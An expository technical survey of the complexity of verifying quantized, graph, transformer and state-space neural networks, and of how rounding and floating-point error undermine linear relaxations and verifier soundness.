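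A neuron needs the weight 1/2^c to shift a string right by c places in this format. The denominator is a 1 followed by c zeros in binary, so it takes c + 1 bits. A shift by a million places takes seven digits in the 2021 format and about a million bits in the 2026 format. Chaining several neurons doesn't reduce the number of bits, because the weights 1/2^a and 1/2^b in sequence shift by a + b places and their denominators take a + b + 2 bits.

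If the weights have short binary expansions, no path through the network can shift a string by more than the length of the query, so the PSPACE algorithm that reads the strings bit by bit needs to store only a moderate number of bits. But the PSPACE upper bound remains unproved for a weight like 1/3 in a format with exponentially wide integer and fractional parts.

The format also affects the lower bound. The gadgets in the proof of the 2021 PSPACE-hardness theorem shift by up to 2^k − 1 places for k universal variables. If the weights were written as fractions, they would need about 2^k bits, so the translation would no longer take polynomial time. Alsmann and colleagues, however, take PSPACE-hardness from this theorem and describe it as independent of the arithmetic.

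### Halving is enough for PSPACE-hardness

A weight of ½ can repair the lower bound. A neuron with this weight that rounds down shifts a string right by one place, and the formulas of Fröhlich and colleagues are PSPACE-hard with shifts by one. The construction is the same as before, with one neuron per shift, but it must account for signed numbers in the 2026 format and left shifts in the formulas. Like the previous derivations, this one goes beyond what the papers state.

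We use a format with one sign bit, one integer bit and f fractional bits, where f is the width of the strings in the formula. A string such as 0101 becomes the binary number 0.0101. Multiplying by ½ and rounding down gives 0.0010, which is the string 0101 >> 1.

The formula also needs a string with ones in all fractional positions and zeros before the point. For this, add a neuron with bias ½ whose weights are all 0. It always outputs 0.1000. Then add an input g, and require

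g = (g >> 1) | 0.1000,

where the constant stands for the output of that neuron. The equation makes the first bit after the point 1, and each later bit must equal its left neighbour, so all fractional bits are 1. The sign bit is 0 because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, and the equation copies this 0 into the integer bit. So g is 0.1111. The bias ½ takes only a few symbols to write down, however large f is.

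Every other variable v gets the condition v & ~g = 0, which keeps it below 1. In the rest of the formula, ~t becomes ~t & g, so that negation affects only the fractional bits. The left shift z = x << 1 becomes the two conditions

- z >> 1 = x & (g >> 1)
- z & 1 = 0

where the constant 1 is the string whose last bit alone is 1. For x = 1011, the first condition says that z >> 1 is 0011, and the second that z ends in 0, so z is 0110. Negative inputs cause no trouble, because the neuron that returns an input and the neuron that halves it both output 0, exactly as they do for the input 0.

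Each shift requires one halving neuron and at most a few extra inputs and conditions, so the translation is polynomial. Queries with bit-vector specifications are therefore PSPACE-hard in fixed-point arithmetic with fractional weights, as in the table of Alsmann and colleagues.

A small change to this construction settles one part of the disagreement. Halving a number involves rounding only if its last bit is 1. The output formula can therefore introduce an input v with v = x & ~1, which is x with its last bit set to 0. The neuron then halves v instead of x. The result is still x >> 1, but the division is exact.

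The query now gives the same answer under every rounding rule. On any input that satisfies the output formula, the idealized network computes the same values as the quantized one. Alsmann and colleagues are therefore right that rounding errors don't cause the PSPACE-hardness. The neurons are still necessary, because without them no condition in the output formula could relate one position of a string to the next.

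## Graph networks, transformers and state-space models in fixed-width arithmetic

A feedforward network has a fixed number of inputs, so the bit-width determines how large a counterexample can be. Graph neural networks accept graphs with any number of vertices, and transformers and state-space models accept texts of any length. Counterexamples for these models can therefore be arbitrarily large, even if every number has only a few bits.

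With exact arithmetic, the counterexample query for these models is often undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly, however much time and memory it uses.

### Verifying a graph network over all graphs

A graph neural network computes a vector for every vertex of a directed graph. The vector initially contains the vertex's features, such as the number of messages an account sends per minute. In each layer, a feedforward network computes the vertex's new vector from its old one and the sum of its successors' old vectors. A vertex's successors are the vertices its edges lead to.

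In *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025) study a problem whose input is a quantized graph network, a bit-width written in unary, and two linear specifications, one for a vertex's features and one for its output. The problem is to decide whether, in every graph, every vertex whose features satisfy the first specification gets an output that satisfies the second.

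In one example, a network detects bots in a social network. For an account that sends x messages per minute, it computes y₁ = ReLU(x/125) and y₂, the total number of messages from the account's successors divided by 1,000. Every account with x ≥ 100 has y₁ ≥ 0.8, so the network satisfies a specification that requires y₁ ≥ 0.6 for these accounts. If the specification requires y₁ ≥ 0.9 instead, an account that sends 100 messages per minute is a counterexample, because its y₁ is 0.8.

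They translate such a problem into a logical formula. Its expressions can contain features, constants, sums, multiples, the activation function and agg(ξ), the sum of the expression ξ over all successors. For the threshold of 0.9, the formula is

x ≥ 100 and y₁ = ReLU(x/125) and y₂ = agg(x)/1000 and not y₁ ≥ 0.9.

Some vertex of some graph satisfies this formula exactly when the property fails. In a deep network, each layer uses the previous layer's expressions several times, so writing them out each time could make the formula exponentially long. Storing each expression only once keeps the translation polynomial.

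### Why the problem is in PSPACE

In a network with m layers, the output of a vertex depends only on the part of the graph reachable from it in at most m steps. It is therefore enough to search trees of depth m. With ten layers and five successors per vertex, the deepest level of such a tree has almost ten million vertices.

The algorithm guesses a value for every expression at the root of the tree and checks that these values are consistent. For each agg(ξ), it guesses the values of ξ at the successors and checks that they sum to the value guessed for agg(ξ). It then repeats the process at each successor in turn, erasing each subtree before starting the next. At any time, it stores only the current branch and the guessed values for successors it hasn't visited yet.

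If the number of successors is unlimited, an algorithm can guess them one by one and store only the running sums. With r sums of n bits each, some combination of sums must repeat after at most 2^(rn) successors. The algorithm can leave out the successors between the repeats, so a counter of about rn bits is enough.

If the number of layers is fixed and the limit on successors is written in unary, the whole tree has polynomial size and can serve as a certificate, so the counterexample query is in NP.

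### PSPACE-hardness with three bits

The lower bound starts from graded modal logic, whose formulas describe a vertex by its own features and by statements of the form "at least k successors satisfy φ". A translation by Barceló and colleagues from 2020 turns each formula into a graph network. The network computes a 1 for every subformula that is true at a vertex and a 0 for every other. Its activation function is the truncated ReLU, which clamps values to the range from 0 to 1:

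| Formula | Value before clamping |
|---|---|
| not φ | 1 − a |
| φ and ψ | a + b − 1 |
| at least k successors satisfy φ | (sum of a over the successors) − k + 1 |

Here a and b are the values of φ and ψ. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 0, which holds exactly when no graph satisfies the formula.

Deciding whether some graph satisfies such a formula is PSPACE-hard because a graph can represent all cases of a QBF. Take the earlier example "for all x₁ there exists x₂ such that for all x₃: (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃)". A modal formula can require the following:

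- The root has a successor with x₁ = 0 and another with x₁ = 1.
- Each of these has a successor, which fixes a value for x₂.
- Each vertex at that level has a successor with x₃ = 0 and another with x₃ = 1.
- Every vertex passes the values of earlier variables on to its successors.
- Both clauses are true at every vertex on the last level.

A tree with nine vertices satisfies these conditions. Its four leaves represent the four cases that the feedforward proof stored as bits of a string. For 100 universal variables, the feedforward proof needs numbers with 2^100 bits, and the graph proof needs a graph with 2^100 leaves. However, this graph is not part of the problem description, and no vertex needs more than two successors. The network has polynomial size, and Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard show that three-bit numbers are enough.

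The graph proof also uses only linear specifications, while the feedforward proof depends on bit-vector specifications. All values in the graph proof are small integers, so rounding has no effect.

### Exact graph networks and global readout

For exact graph networks with rational weights, the complexity of verification depends heavily on the activation function. Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024), in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, study how hard it is to decide whether some vertex of some graph gets an output of at least ½. With the truncated ReLU, this problem is PSPACE-complete, as in the quantized case. With the ordinary ReLU, it is NEXPTIME-complete if each vertex sums only its successors' values, and undecidable if vertices can also sum their predecessors' values.

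The truncated ReLU keeps the set of possible values finite even in exact arithmetic. If a vertex multiplies its number of marked successors by 1/k and clamps the result, only the k + 1 values 0, 1/k, …, 1 can occur. The ordinary ReLU has no upper limit, so a network can count arbitrarily many vertices. Graph size also matters. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2022) had already found verification over the reals undecidable for some unbounded specifications and decidable for bounded ones.

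Many graph networks also have a global readout, which adds the sum over all vertices to the input of every layer. With exact arithmetic and the ordinary ReLU, the readout makes verification undecidable. For quantized networks, verification is decidable but harder than without a readout. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NEXPTIME-complete.

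The search by branches no longer works, because all vertices share the same global sums. Chernobrovkin and colleagues instead sort vertices into types, each of which assigns a value to every expression in the formula. There are at most exponentially many types, so they write a formula of exponential length to specify how many vertices of each type the graph must have. They assume that overflowing sums stay at the maximum and that multiplying by a count gives the same result as repeated addition. The second assumption holds in some fixed-point formats but not in floating-point arithmetic.

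### Transformers with exact arithmetic

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each symbol of a text, usually together with its position, into a vector. In each layer, every position computes a score for each position in the text, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. This step is called attention. A small ReLU network then combines the average with the position's own vector.

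*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether an encoder, which classifies a text instead of continuing it, accepts any text at all. This question covers the counterexample query if the encoder's condition for accepting includes the forbidden behaviour.

With exact arithmetic, it is undecidable whether a transformer encoder accepts any text. The proof treats each text as a triangle of tiles, with rows of length 1, 2, 3 and so on. The encoder computes each tile's row and column from its position number. Attention then compares the tile with its neighbour in the same row and with the tile below it, so the second tile in the text, for example, is compared with the fourth. The encoder accepts exactly the texts in which all neighbouring tiles match and the first and last tiles are the required ones. Successive rows can represent successive steps of a computer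 program, so no algorithm can decide whether such a triangle exists.

The proof still works if the width grows with the logarithm of the text length, because that is enough to store the row and column numbers exactly.

Verification can be undecidable even for transformers that have no information about positions. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves this for transformers with two attention layers, which can check polynomial equations between the numbers of times that different symbols occur. Deciding whether such an equation has a solution in whole numbers is Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) shows that transformers that write out intermediate steps before they answer can simulate any computer program, which also rules out a general verification algorithm.

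### Transformers with fixed width

In fixed-width arithmetic, averages lose information about long texts. If m positions share the highest score and each gets the weight 1/m, then with eight fractional bits and rounding down, this weight becomes 0 once m exceeds 256.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange use this limit to show that satisfiability is in NEXPTIME if the positional encoding is periodic. One can shorten any very long accepted text by cutting out pieces whose length is a multiple of the period, without changing the result. The shortest accepted text therefore has at most exponential length, so an algorithm can guess it and run the encoder on it.

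They also prove NEXPTIME-hardness, but only for encoders with arbitrary position encodings. To reject texts above an exponential length, the encoder needs a period at least that long, and the period counts towards the size of the problem. So the two bounds don't establish NEXPTIME-completeness for either kind of encoder.

Their argument that the problem is decidable for arbitrary encodings requires the position number itself to have a fixed width, so that it eventually repeats or stays at its maximum. Without this condition, the encoding could give position i the value 1 exactly when some computer program stops after i steps. An encoder that accepts when the last position has the value 1 would then accept some text exactly when the program stops, and whether a program stops is undecidable.

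Many transformers also use a mask, which lets each position attend only to earlier positions. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) show in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that masks can make the problem harder. In their model, each position copies the vector of the highest-scoring position, choosing the leftmost or rightmost if there is a tie. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, contains NEXPTIME.

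The proof uses texts of the form 0000a#0001b#0010c#…, in which a binary counter numbers the symbols. At each #, the transformer uses attention to find the previous # and checks that the counter has gone up by 1. An n-bit counter can thus force a row of 2^n symbols. More rows of the same kind follow, and at each symbol, attention can select the most recent symbol with the same counter value, which is in the same position in the previous row. The rows can therefore record the memory of a computer with 2^n cells at successive steps. Such a computer can count to 2^(2^n), so the shortest accepted text can be doubly exponentially long.

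This is consistent with the exponential limit for encoders because encoders have no mask. The hardness proof needs only a constant number of bits per value, and the upper bound holds even for exact rational weights. Unlike averaging, copying a single vector creates no new fractions, so the set of possible values is already finite.

### State-space models

State-space models are an alternative to transformers that read a text from left to right and update a state vector h with every symbol:

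h_t = A_t · h_(t−1) + u_t

Here u_t depends on the current symbol. In time-invariant models, the matrix A_t is always the same. In diagonal models, it can depend on the symbol but has non-zero entries only on the diagonal. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, obtain the results in the last two columns below, and those for encoders come from Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange:

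| Restriction | Transformer encoders | Diagonal models | Time-invariant models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact arithmetic) | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Width logarithmic in text length | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Text length limited, limit in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Text length limited, limit in binary | NEXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME | NP-hard, in NEXPTIME |
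| Constant width | Not treated separately | PSPACE-complete from 6 bits | In PSPACE |
| Width in unary | In NEXPTIME (periodic positions) | PSPACE-complete | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| Width in binary | Not treated | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE |

At fixed width, a model with L layers, d dimensions and b bits per number has a state of about Ldb bits. It is therefore a finite automaton, and the symbol-by-symbol search used for feedforward networks gives an upper bound here too. The state's length is polynomial if b is written in unary and exponential if b is written in binary.

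To prove undecidability, Alsmann and Lange use counter machines, simple programs that can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, and test whether it is 0. The input text lists the steps of a run. The first layer tracks the counters, the second checks each step against the previous one, and the third adds up the errors.

The second layer needs to store the previous symbol, which it does with the update h_t = h_(t−1)/4 + x_t. For the bits 1, 0, 1, this gives 1, 0.25 and 1.0625. A value between 1 and 9/8 means that the current bit is 1 and the previous bit was 0. The other three combinations have their own ranges, and six bits are enough to distinguish all four.

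Alsmann and Lange leave the gaps in the last two rows open, but adding a third counter to their proof, a step not in their paper, closes them. Three counters can simulate a computer with s memory cells if each counter can reach about 2^s. Two of them store the memory to the left and right of the current cell as binary numbers, and the third helps double and halve these numbers. A b-bit state-space model can maintain such counters exactly for s roughly proportional to b.

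If b is written in unary, the model can therefore check computations that use polynomial memory, which makes the problem PSPACE-hard. If b is written in binary, the memory is exponential and the problem is EXPSPACE-hard. The text has to list every step of the computation, but the text isn't part of the problem description. The argument assumes that overflowing sums stay at the maximum, so the error count can't return to 0. The matrices in this proof are both constant and diagonal, so for both kinds of model the problem is PSPACE-complete with the width in unary and EXPSPACE-complete with the width in binary.

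### Why fixed width has the opposite effect on feedforward networks

If the input can be arbitrarily long, exact numbers can act as unlimited memory. The counters of a state-space model and the averages of a transformer can store more information as the input grows. Fixed-width arithmetic limits this memory, which can make an undecidable verification problem decidable.

A feedforward network performs the same number of operations on every input, so exact arithmetic doesn't give it unlimited memory. Verifying it in exact arithmetic is NP-complete, so the problem is decidable even without quantization. Alsmann and colleagues proved that verification is also NP-complete for an already quantized network. It becomes harder for some combinations of binary-encoded bit widths and bit-vector specifications.

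For models with inputs of unlimited size, small numbers don't bring the problem down to NP:

| Model | Sufficient width for hardness | Complexity at that width |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | 3 bits | NP-complete |
| Graph network without readout | 3 bits | PSPACE-complete |
| Diagonal state-space model | 6 bits | PSPACE-complete |
| Masked transformer that copies one vector | A constant number of bits | EXPSPACE-complete |

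Limiting the size of the input lowers the complexity. The query is NP-complete for encoders and state-space models if the maximum text length is written in unary, and Chernobrovkin and colleagues prove the same for quantized graph networks with readout if the number of vertices is bounded.

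## How rounding breaks convexity and weakens linear relaxations

An idealized network is affine (linear plus a constant) under a fixed activation pattern, so one linear program can check that pattern. The inputs that follow the pattern and violate a linear property form a polytope, a region with flat sides. For example, in the earlier network that computes the distance between x₁ and x₂, the inputs that follow the pattern 1, 0 and give an output of at least 0.9 form a triangle with corners (0.9, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.1).

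Without rounding, the inputs that follow a given activation pattern and violate a linear property form a polytope, which is convex. Solvers also use convexity when they don't know the activation pattern, by enclosing the graph of each ReLU in a convex shape. With rounding, the violating inputs may not form a convex set even when the pattern is fixed, and convex shapes fit the neurons' graphs badly.

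### The triangle around a ReLU

A network has too many activation patterns to try them all, so most solvers first compute bounds that hold for every pattern. Suppose the weighted sum x of a ReLU lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The crudest bound on the output y is the interval from 0 to u, which ignores how y depends on x. The triangle relaxation keeps part of this dependence with three inequalities:

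- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The third inequality bounds the ReLU from above by the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The vertical gap between this line and the ReLU is largest at x = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l). For l = −1 and u = 3, the gap is 3/4.

A linear program can then maximize, over the triangles of all neurons, the quantity that the property requires to stay below a threshold. If the maximum is below the threshold, the property holds. If it isn't, the result is inconclusive, because the solution may be a combination of values that the network never produces.

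Solvers trade precision for speed. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks three common methods. Interval bounds are the fastest and loosest. DeepPoly gives each neuron linear bounds and substitutes them backwards through the network in one pass. α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes of these bounds by gradient descent, which takes longer but gives the tightest bounds of the three.

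All of these methods benefit from smaller intervals. On an interval of width w, the triangle's gap is at most w/4, so halving the width halves this bound. The gap disappears once the interval no longer contains 0.

### The strip around a staircase

A right shift turns the sloping line t = s/2^c into a staircase. For c = 2, the sums 0 to 3 give 0, the sums 4 to 7 give 1, and the sums 8 to 11 give 2. Two parallel lines enclose the staircase:

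(s − (2^c − 1))/2^c ≤ t ≤ s/2^c

The upper line touches the left end of every step, and the lower line touches the right end. The vertical distance between them is 1 − 1/2^c, which is 3/4 for c = 2. If t must be an integer, the two inequalities that keep it between these lines describe a shift exactly. A linear program drops that requirement and allows every point in the strip between the lines.

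Shrinking the interval hardly tightens the relaxation until the interval contains very few integers. Suppose an interval has m possible sums on each side of a jump, where m is at most 2^c. The smallest convex region around the corresponding input-output points has a vertical gap of 1 − 1/m. The next table compares this gap for c = 8 with the gap for a ReLU over an equally wide interval centred on 0. Widths and gaps are in units of the neuron's output.

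| Sums in the interval | Width | Gap for the ReLU | Gap for the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.996 |
| 128 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.984 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 |

If only two sums are possible, the convex region is the line segment between their two points, so it is exact at both and the gap is 0. The gap is also 0 if the whole interval lies on one step, because the output is then constant.

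In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) treat the sum as a real number and round it to the nearest integer. Their bound is exact if the interval crosses no rounding jump. Otherwise, if the clamp has no effect, the bound is a strip that extends ½ above and below the sum, and they prove that no narrower strip would be sound. The strip's height is therefore 1, however short the interval around the jump.

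For wide intervals, the clamp loosens the relaxation more than rounding does. Suppose a 4-bit neuron with outputs from 0 to 15 has sums between −10 and 25 after division by the shift. Clamping alone requires a strip of height 6, while the formula by Debbas and colleagues for rounding and clamping together gives about 6.43. Rounding is the main obstacle on narrow intervals, where the relaxation of an idealized network would be nearly exact.

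### A network that alternates between 0 and 1

A network with two hidden neurons shows how rounding breaks convexity. One neuron passes on the input x, and the other shifts it right by one place. The output neuron subtracts twice the second value from the first:

y = x − 2⌊x/2⌋

In exact arithmetic, the output would be x − 2(x/2) = 0 for every input, but in the quantized network it is 0 for even inputs and 1 for odd ones. The set of inputs with output 0 is therefore not convex, because it contains 0 and 2 but not 1.

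Both hidden neurons follow the formula for active neurons on every input, so the activation pattern is fixed. In an idealized network, this would leave a single polytope to check. Here, the inputs with output 0 form eight separate points if x has four bits and 128 if x has eight. Henzinger and colleagues describe the same problem for a single neuron, whose activation function is made of constant pieces. They write that the number of pieces grows exponentially with the bit-width, which makes linear programming techniques extremely inefficient.

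For this network, the strip gives (x − 1)/2 ≤ ⌊x/2⌋ ≤ x/2, and therefore 0 ≤ y ≤ 1. Both limits are correct, but the relaxation can't tell which inputs give 0 and which give 1. This prevents it from proving some simple properties. Suppose a second output computes the same function of x + 1:

| x | First output | Second output | Total | Total allowed by the strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
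| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |

The property "the total is at least 1" holds for every input, but the strips allow a total of 0. Replacing them with the smallest convex region for each neuron doesn't help if x ranges over 2, 3 and 4. At x = 3, the linear program still allows 1.5 for ⌊3/2⌋ and 2 for ⌊4/2⌋, which makes both outputs 0. The relaxation becomes exact only when x ranges over two consecutive inputs, such as 2 and 3.

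The values 1.5 and 2 are what exact division would give, because the upper line of the strip, t = s/2^c, is division without rounding. A run of the same network in exact arithmetic therefore satisfies all the strip inequalities. So a relaxation built only from these strips can't prove a property that fails in exact arithmetic, even when rounding makes the property true.

### Tighter descriptions of one neuron

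A strip relates a neuron's output only to its weighted sum. Relating the output to each input separately can be tighter. For example, if the inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, the output y = ⌊(x₁ + x₂)/2⌋ is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The strip gives y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2, which allows y = ½ when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The inequalities y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ x₂ rule this out.

*Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (Anh-Nguyen and Huchette, 2022) derives such inequalities for staircase functions, which include both ReLUs and quantized activation functions. A complete description of a neuron can require exponentially many inequalities, as many as 2^n even for a ReLU with n non-zero weights, so the method adds inequalities only when the current solution violates them. For a neuron with n inputs and k steps, the algorithm finds a violated inequality in time proportional to n log n +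 max(k, n). The inequalities give the best possible linear description of each neuron, but they don't capture how the rounding errors of different neurons are related.

An exact encoding has to restore the integer constraints that the linear relaxation drops. *QVIP* (2022) uses integer linear programming and gives each possible output value of a neuron its own Boolean variable, which takes 64 variables per neuron in its small example network. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, also starts from the bit-precise computation and encodes it as a mixed-integer program, which combines integer and real variables.

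### How the errors grow from layer to layer

The next layer multiplies the uncertainty from each strip by a weight, adds up the results and then rounds again. Suppose the shift is 2 and the absolute values of a neuron's weights, divided by 2² to account for the shift, add up to A. If the values entering the neuron are uncertain by E, its output is uncertain by up to

A·E + 3/4.

For A = 10, the uncertainty is 0.75 after the first layer, 8.25 after the second, 83.25 after the third and 833.25 after the fourth. An 8-bit neuron can output only values from 0 to 255, so by the fourth layer the bound contains no information. For A = ½, the uncertainty stays below 1.5. These figures exclude the gaps that the ReLUs add.

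Some of this growth comes from treating related errors as independent. Debbas and colleagues reduce it with zonotopes, which describe each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms between −1 and 1. If a = 5 + ½ε and b = 3 + ½ε, the noise cancels and a − b is exactly 2. With intervals, a lies between 4.5 and 5.5 and b between 2.5 and 3.5, so the bounds on a − b are 1 and 3.

Rounding limits this advantage because every neuron that crosses a jump adds a new noise term, and the analysis has no information about how that term relates to the others. Debbas and colleagues halve the number of new terms by treating rounding and clamping as one step.

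### Sound bounds for quantized networks

Linear relaxations remain sound for quantized networks if they include the rounding errors. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) adds rounding to the bound computation of the solver Marabou by letting each rounded value differ from its input by at most ½, and simulates the clamp with ReLUs. Sometimes the resulting bounds prove the property directly. Otherwise, they can show that certain neurons are always active or always inactive, which simplifies the integer program solved next.

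Another approach is to bound the difference between the quantized network and the original. Suppose that in the original network the score of the correct class leads by at least 0.8 on every allowed input, and that quantization changes this lead by at most 0.5. The quantized network still classifies all these inputs correctly. If the bound on the change were 1, the argument would be inconclusive.

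Debbas and colleagues compute such difference bounds for ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and compare their method with the symbolic analysis in QEBVerif, an earlier tool. For the two smallest input regions, zonotopes with extra linear constraints gave bounds that were about 70–85% narrower on average and took 65–80% less time. The improvement varied with the bit-width, and QEBVerif's bounds were tighter on larger regions. Plain zonotopes without the constraints were nearly 300 times faster than QEBVerif on average, but their bounds were looser.

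In tests, a simpler method that only keeps each neuron's output between its lowest and highest possible values ran 35–46% faster than one using the tightest possible constraints for each neuron, and its bounds were less than 0.6% wider. This suggests that most of the remaining imprecision doesn't come from describing single neurons too loosely.

### Rounding after every floating-point operation

The quantized neuron adds up its products exactly and rounds once, whereas floating-point hardware rounds after every addition and multiplication. Each floating-point rounding error is tiny relative to the result. *TAO* (2025) uses the standard model, in which the computed result of one operation is the exact result times 1 + δ. For 32-bit numbers, |δ| is at most 2^−24, or about 6 × 10^−8.

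These errors accumulate over a long sum. If u is the largest possible δ, the error of a sum with n terms is at most about n·u times the sum of the terms' absolute values, provided n·u is much smaller than 1. For 1,000 terms in 32-bit arithmetic, n·u is about 0.00006. The 16-bit format float16 has u = 2^−11, so a sum of 3,072 terms has n·u = 1.5 and the bound becomes useless.

The bound depends on the absolute values of the terms, so the error can be far larger than the final result if large terms cancel. For example, when hardware computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 doesn't fit in the 24 significant bits, so the hardware rounds it to 2^24 and the result is 0. The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, or in 32-bit arithmetic if the hardware subtracts 2^24 before adding 1.

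The order of operations therefore matters, and different processors and libraries use different orders. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example with 64-bit numbers and shows the interval that a verifier would compute if it rounded its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up:

| Order | Computed result | Verifier's interval |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
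| (1 + 2^53) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | exactly 2^53 + 2 |

A verifier that uses the third order would conclude that the sum is always 2^53 + 2. This is true in exact arithmetic but false on hardware that uses either of the other orders. So even a verifier that rounds carefully can be wrong if the deployed network adds in a different order. Integer sums are the same in every order as long as nothing overflows.

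### Verified networks that fail as deployed

These small errors can invalidate a proof. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) studied image classifiers with MIPVerify, which is supposed to either prove robustness or find a counterexample. When they changed one pixel by at most a millionth, the outputs fluctuated irregularly, although no ReLU switched between active and inactive. So the network as executed is not affine even under a fixed activation pattern.

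They then searched for images that the solver had certified as robust by a margin smaller than these fluctuations. For each of several implementations in the software library PyTorch, they found a nearby image that the network classified differently. The implementations round differently, so a counterexample for one may not work for another. Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks as one solution, since integer arithmetic avoids floating-point errors.

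The verifier's own calculations are a second source of error, because most solvers use ordinary floating-point arithmetic internally. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot describe a significant gap between the soundness of verifiers in theory and in their implementations.

Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't account for rounding errors in the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified program that calculates with exact fractions and found that it issued false certificates for networks that run in floating point. For three normally trained 32-bit networks, the counterexamples involved perturbations of only about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. A search found no counterexamples at the perturbation sizes that researchers normally test.

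The result changed when Murray modified the networks so that large internal values cancel in exact arithmetic. The search then refuted 24 certificates for ordinary test images of handwritten digits, and 204 and 370 for the other two networks. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. Szász describes a related attack from 2025 that uses a network that behaves safely in the verifier's environment but harmfully under a different precision or order of summation. Rounding errors therefore seem harmless for many ordinary networks at ordinary perturbation sizes, but a proof over the real numbers does not protect against someone who controls the weights.

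### Sound verification of floating-point networks

Murray's certification method allows for rounding by subtracting an error bound from the network's margin, the lead of the predicted class over another class. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving the input by a distance d changes the exact margin by at most L·d. The floating-point network has no useful constant of this kind, since two almost identical inputs can fall on different sides of a rounding threshold. The method therefore switches to exact arithmetic and back:

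1. Run the network on the input x and subtract the largest possible rounding error from its margin. This gives a lower bound on the exact margin at x.
2. Subtract L·ε, which gives a lower bound on the exact margin everywhere within distance ε of x.
3. Subtract the largest possible rounding error for any input in that region, which gives a lower bound on the floating-point margin there.

If the final value is positive for every competing class, no perturbation of size ε or less can change the classification. The method also checks that no calculation overflows. Its error bound holds for any order of summation.

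The rounding errors grow through the layers in the same way as the strips above. If D is the error bound after one layer, the bound after the next is αD + β, where α is the most that the layer can amplify an existing error and β is the rounding error it adds. β increases with the number of terms in each sum and the size of the values. Murray tightens the result by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how far the two runs differ.

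For comparison, Murray used GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that also accounts for rounding. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and each method proved robust. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, and the two EMNIST rows use different sets of classes.

| Images | Murray, exact | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
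|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

The test conditions favoured GPUPoly, which had to cover a smaller set of perturbations and ran in a configuration that undercounts its 32-bit rounding errors. In its original 32-bit configuration, GPUPoly verified almost nothing on four of the five networks. Murray attributes the difference to where the methods add their error terms. GPUPoly adds an error term to every product, so the terms compound through the width and depth of the network, while Murray's method adds a single error bound to the margin.

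The number of certificates lost to rounding depends largely on the format's precision. Neither method lost any in 64-bit arithmetic, and neither could certify anything in float16. Wider networks also lose more because their sums are longer. In a series of networks for a physics dataset, increasing the width from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer raised the loss from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. Using measurements from the 64-bit run recovered roughly four fifths of this loss.

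As of February 2026, Szász was also preparing two verifiers for publication, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that account for different orders of summation.

Verifiers can also check the network's program code directly, with every floating-point operation as written. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 such problems. With its default treatment of mathematical library functions, the verifier ESBMC solved 162 correctly and gave no wrong answers, but ran out of time on 539 and out of memory on 211. CBMC solved 371 correctly and reported 121 violations that don't exist. According to Murray, the largest network in this benchmark has about 170,000 parameters, fewer than the smallest network in the table above.

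## How rounding breaks monotonicity and branch-and-bound

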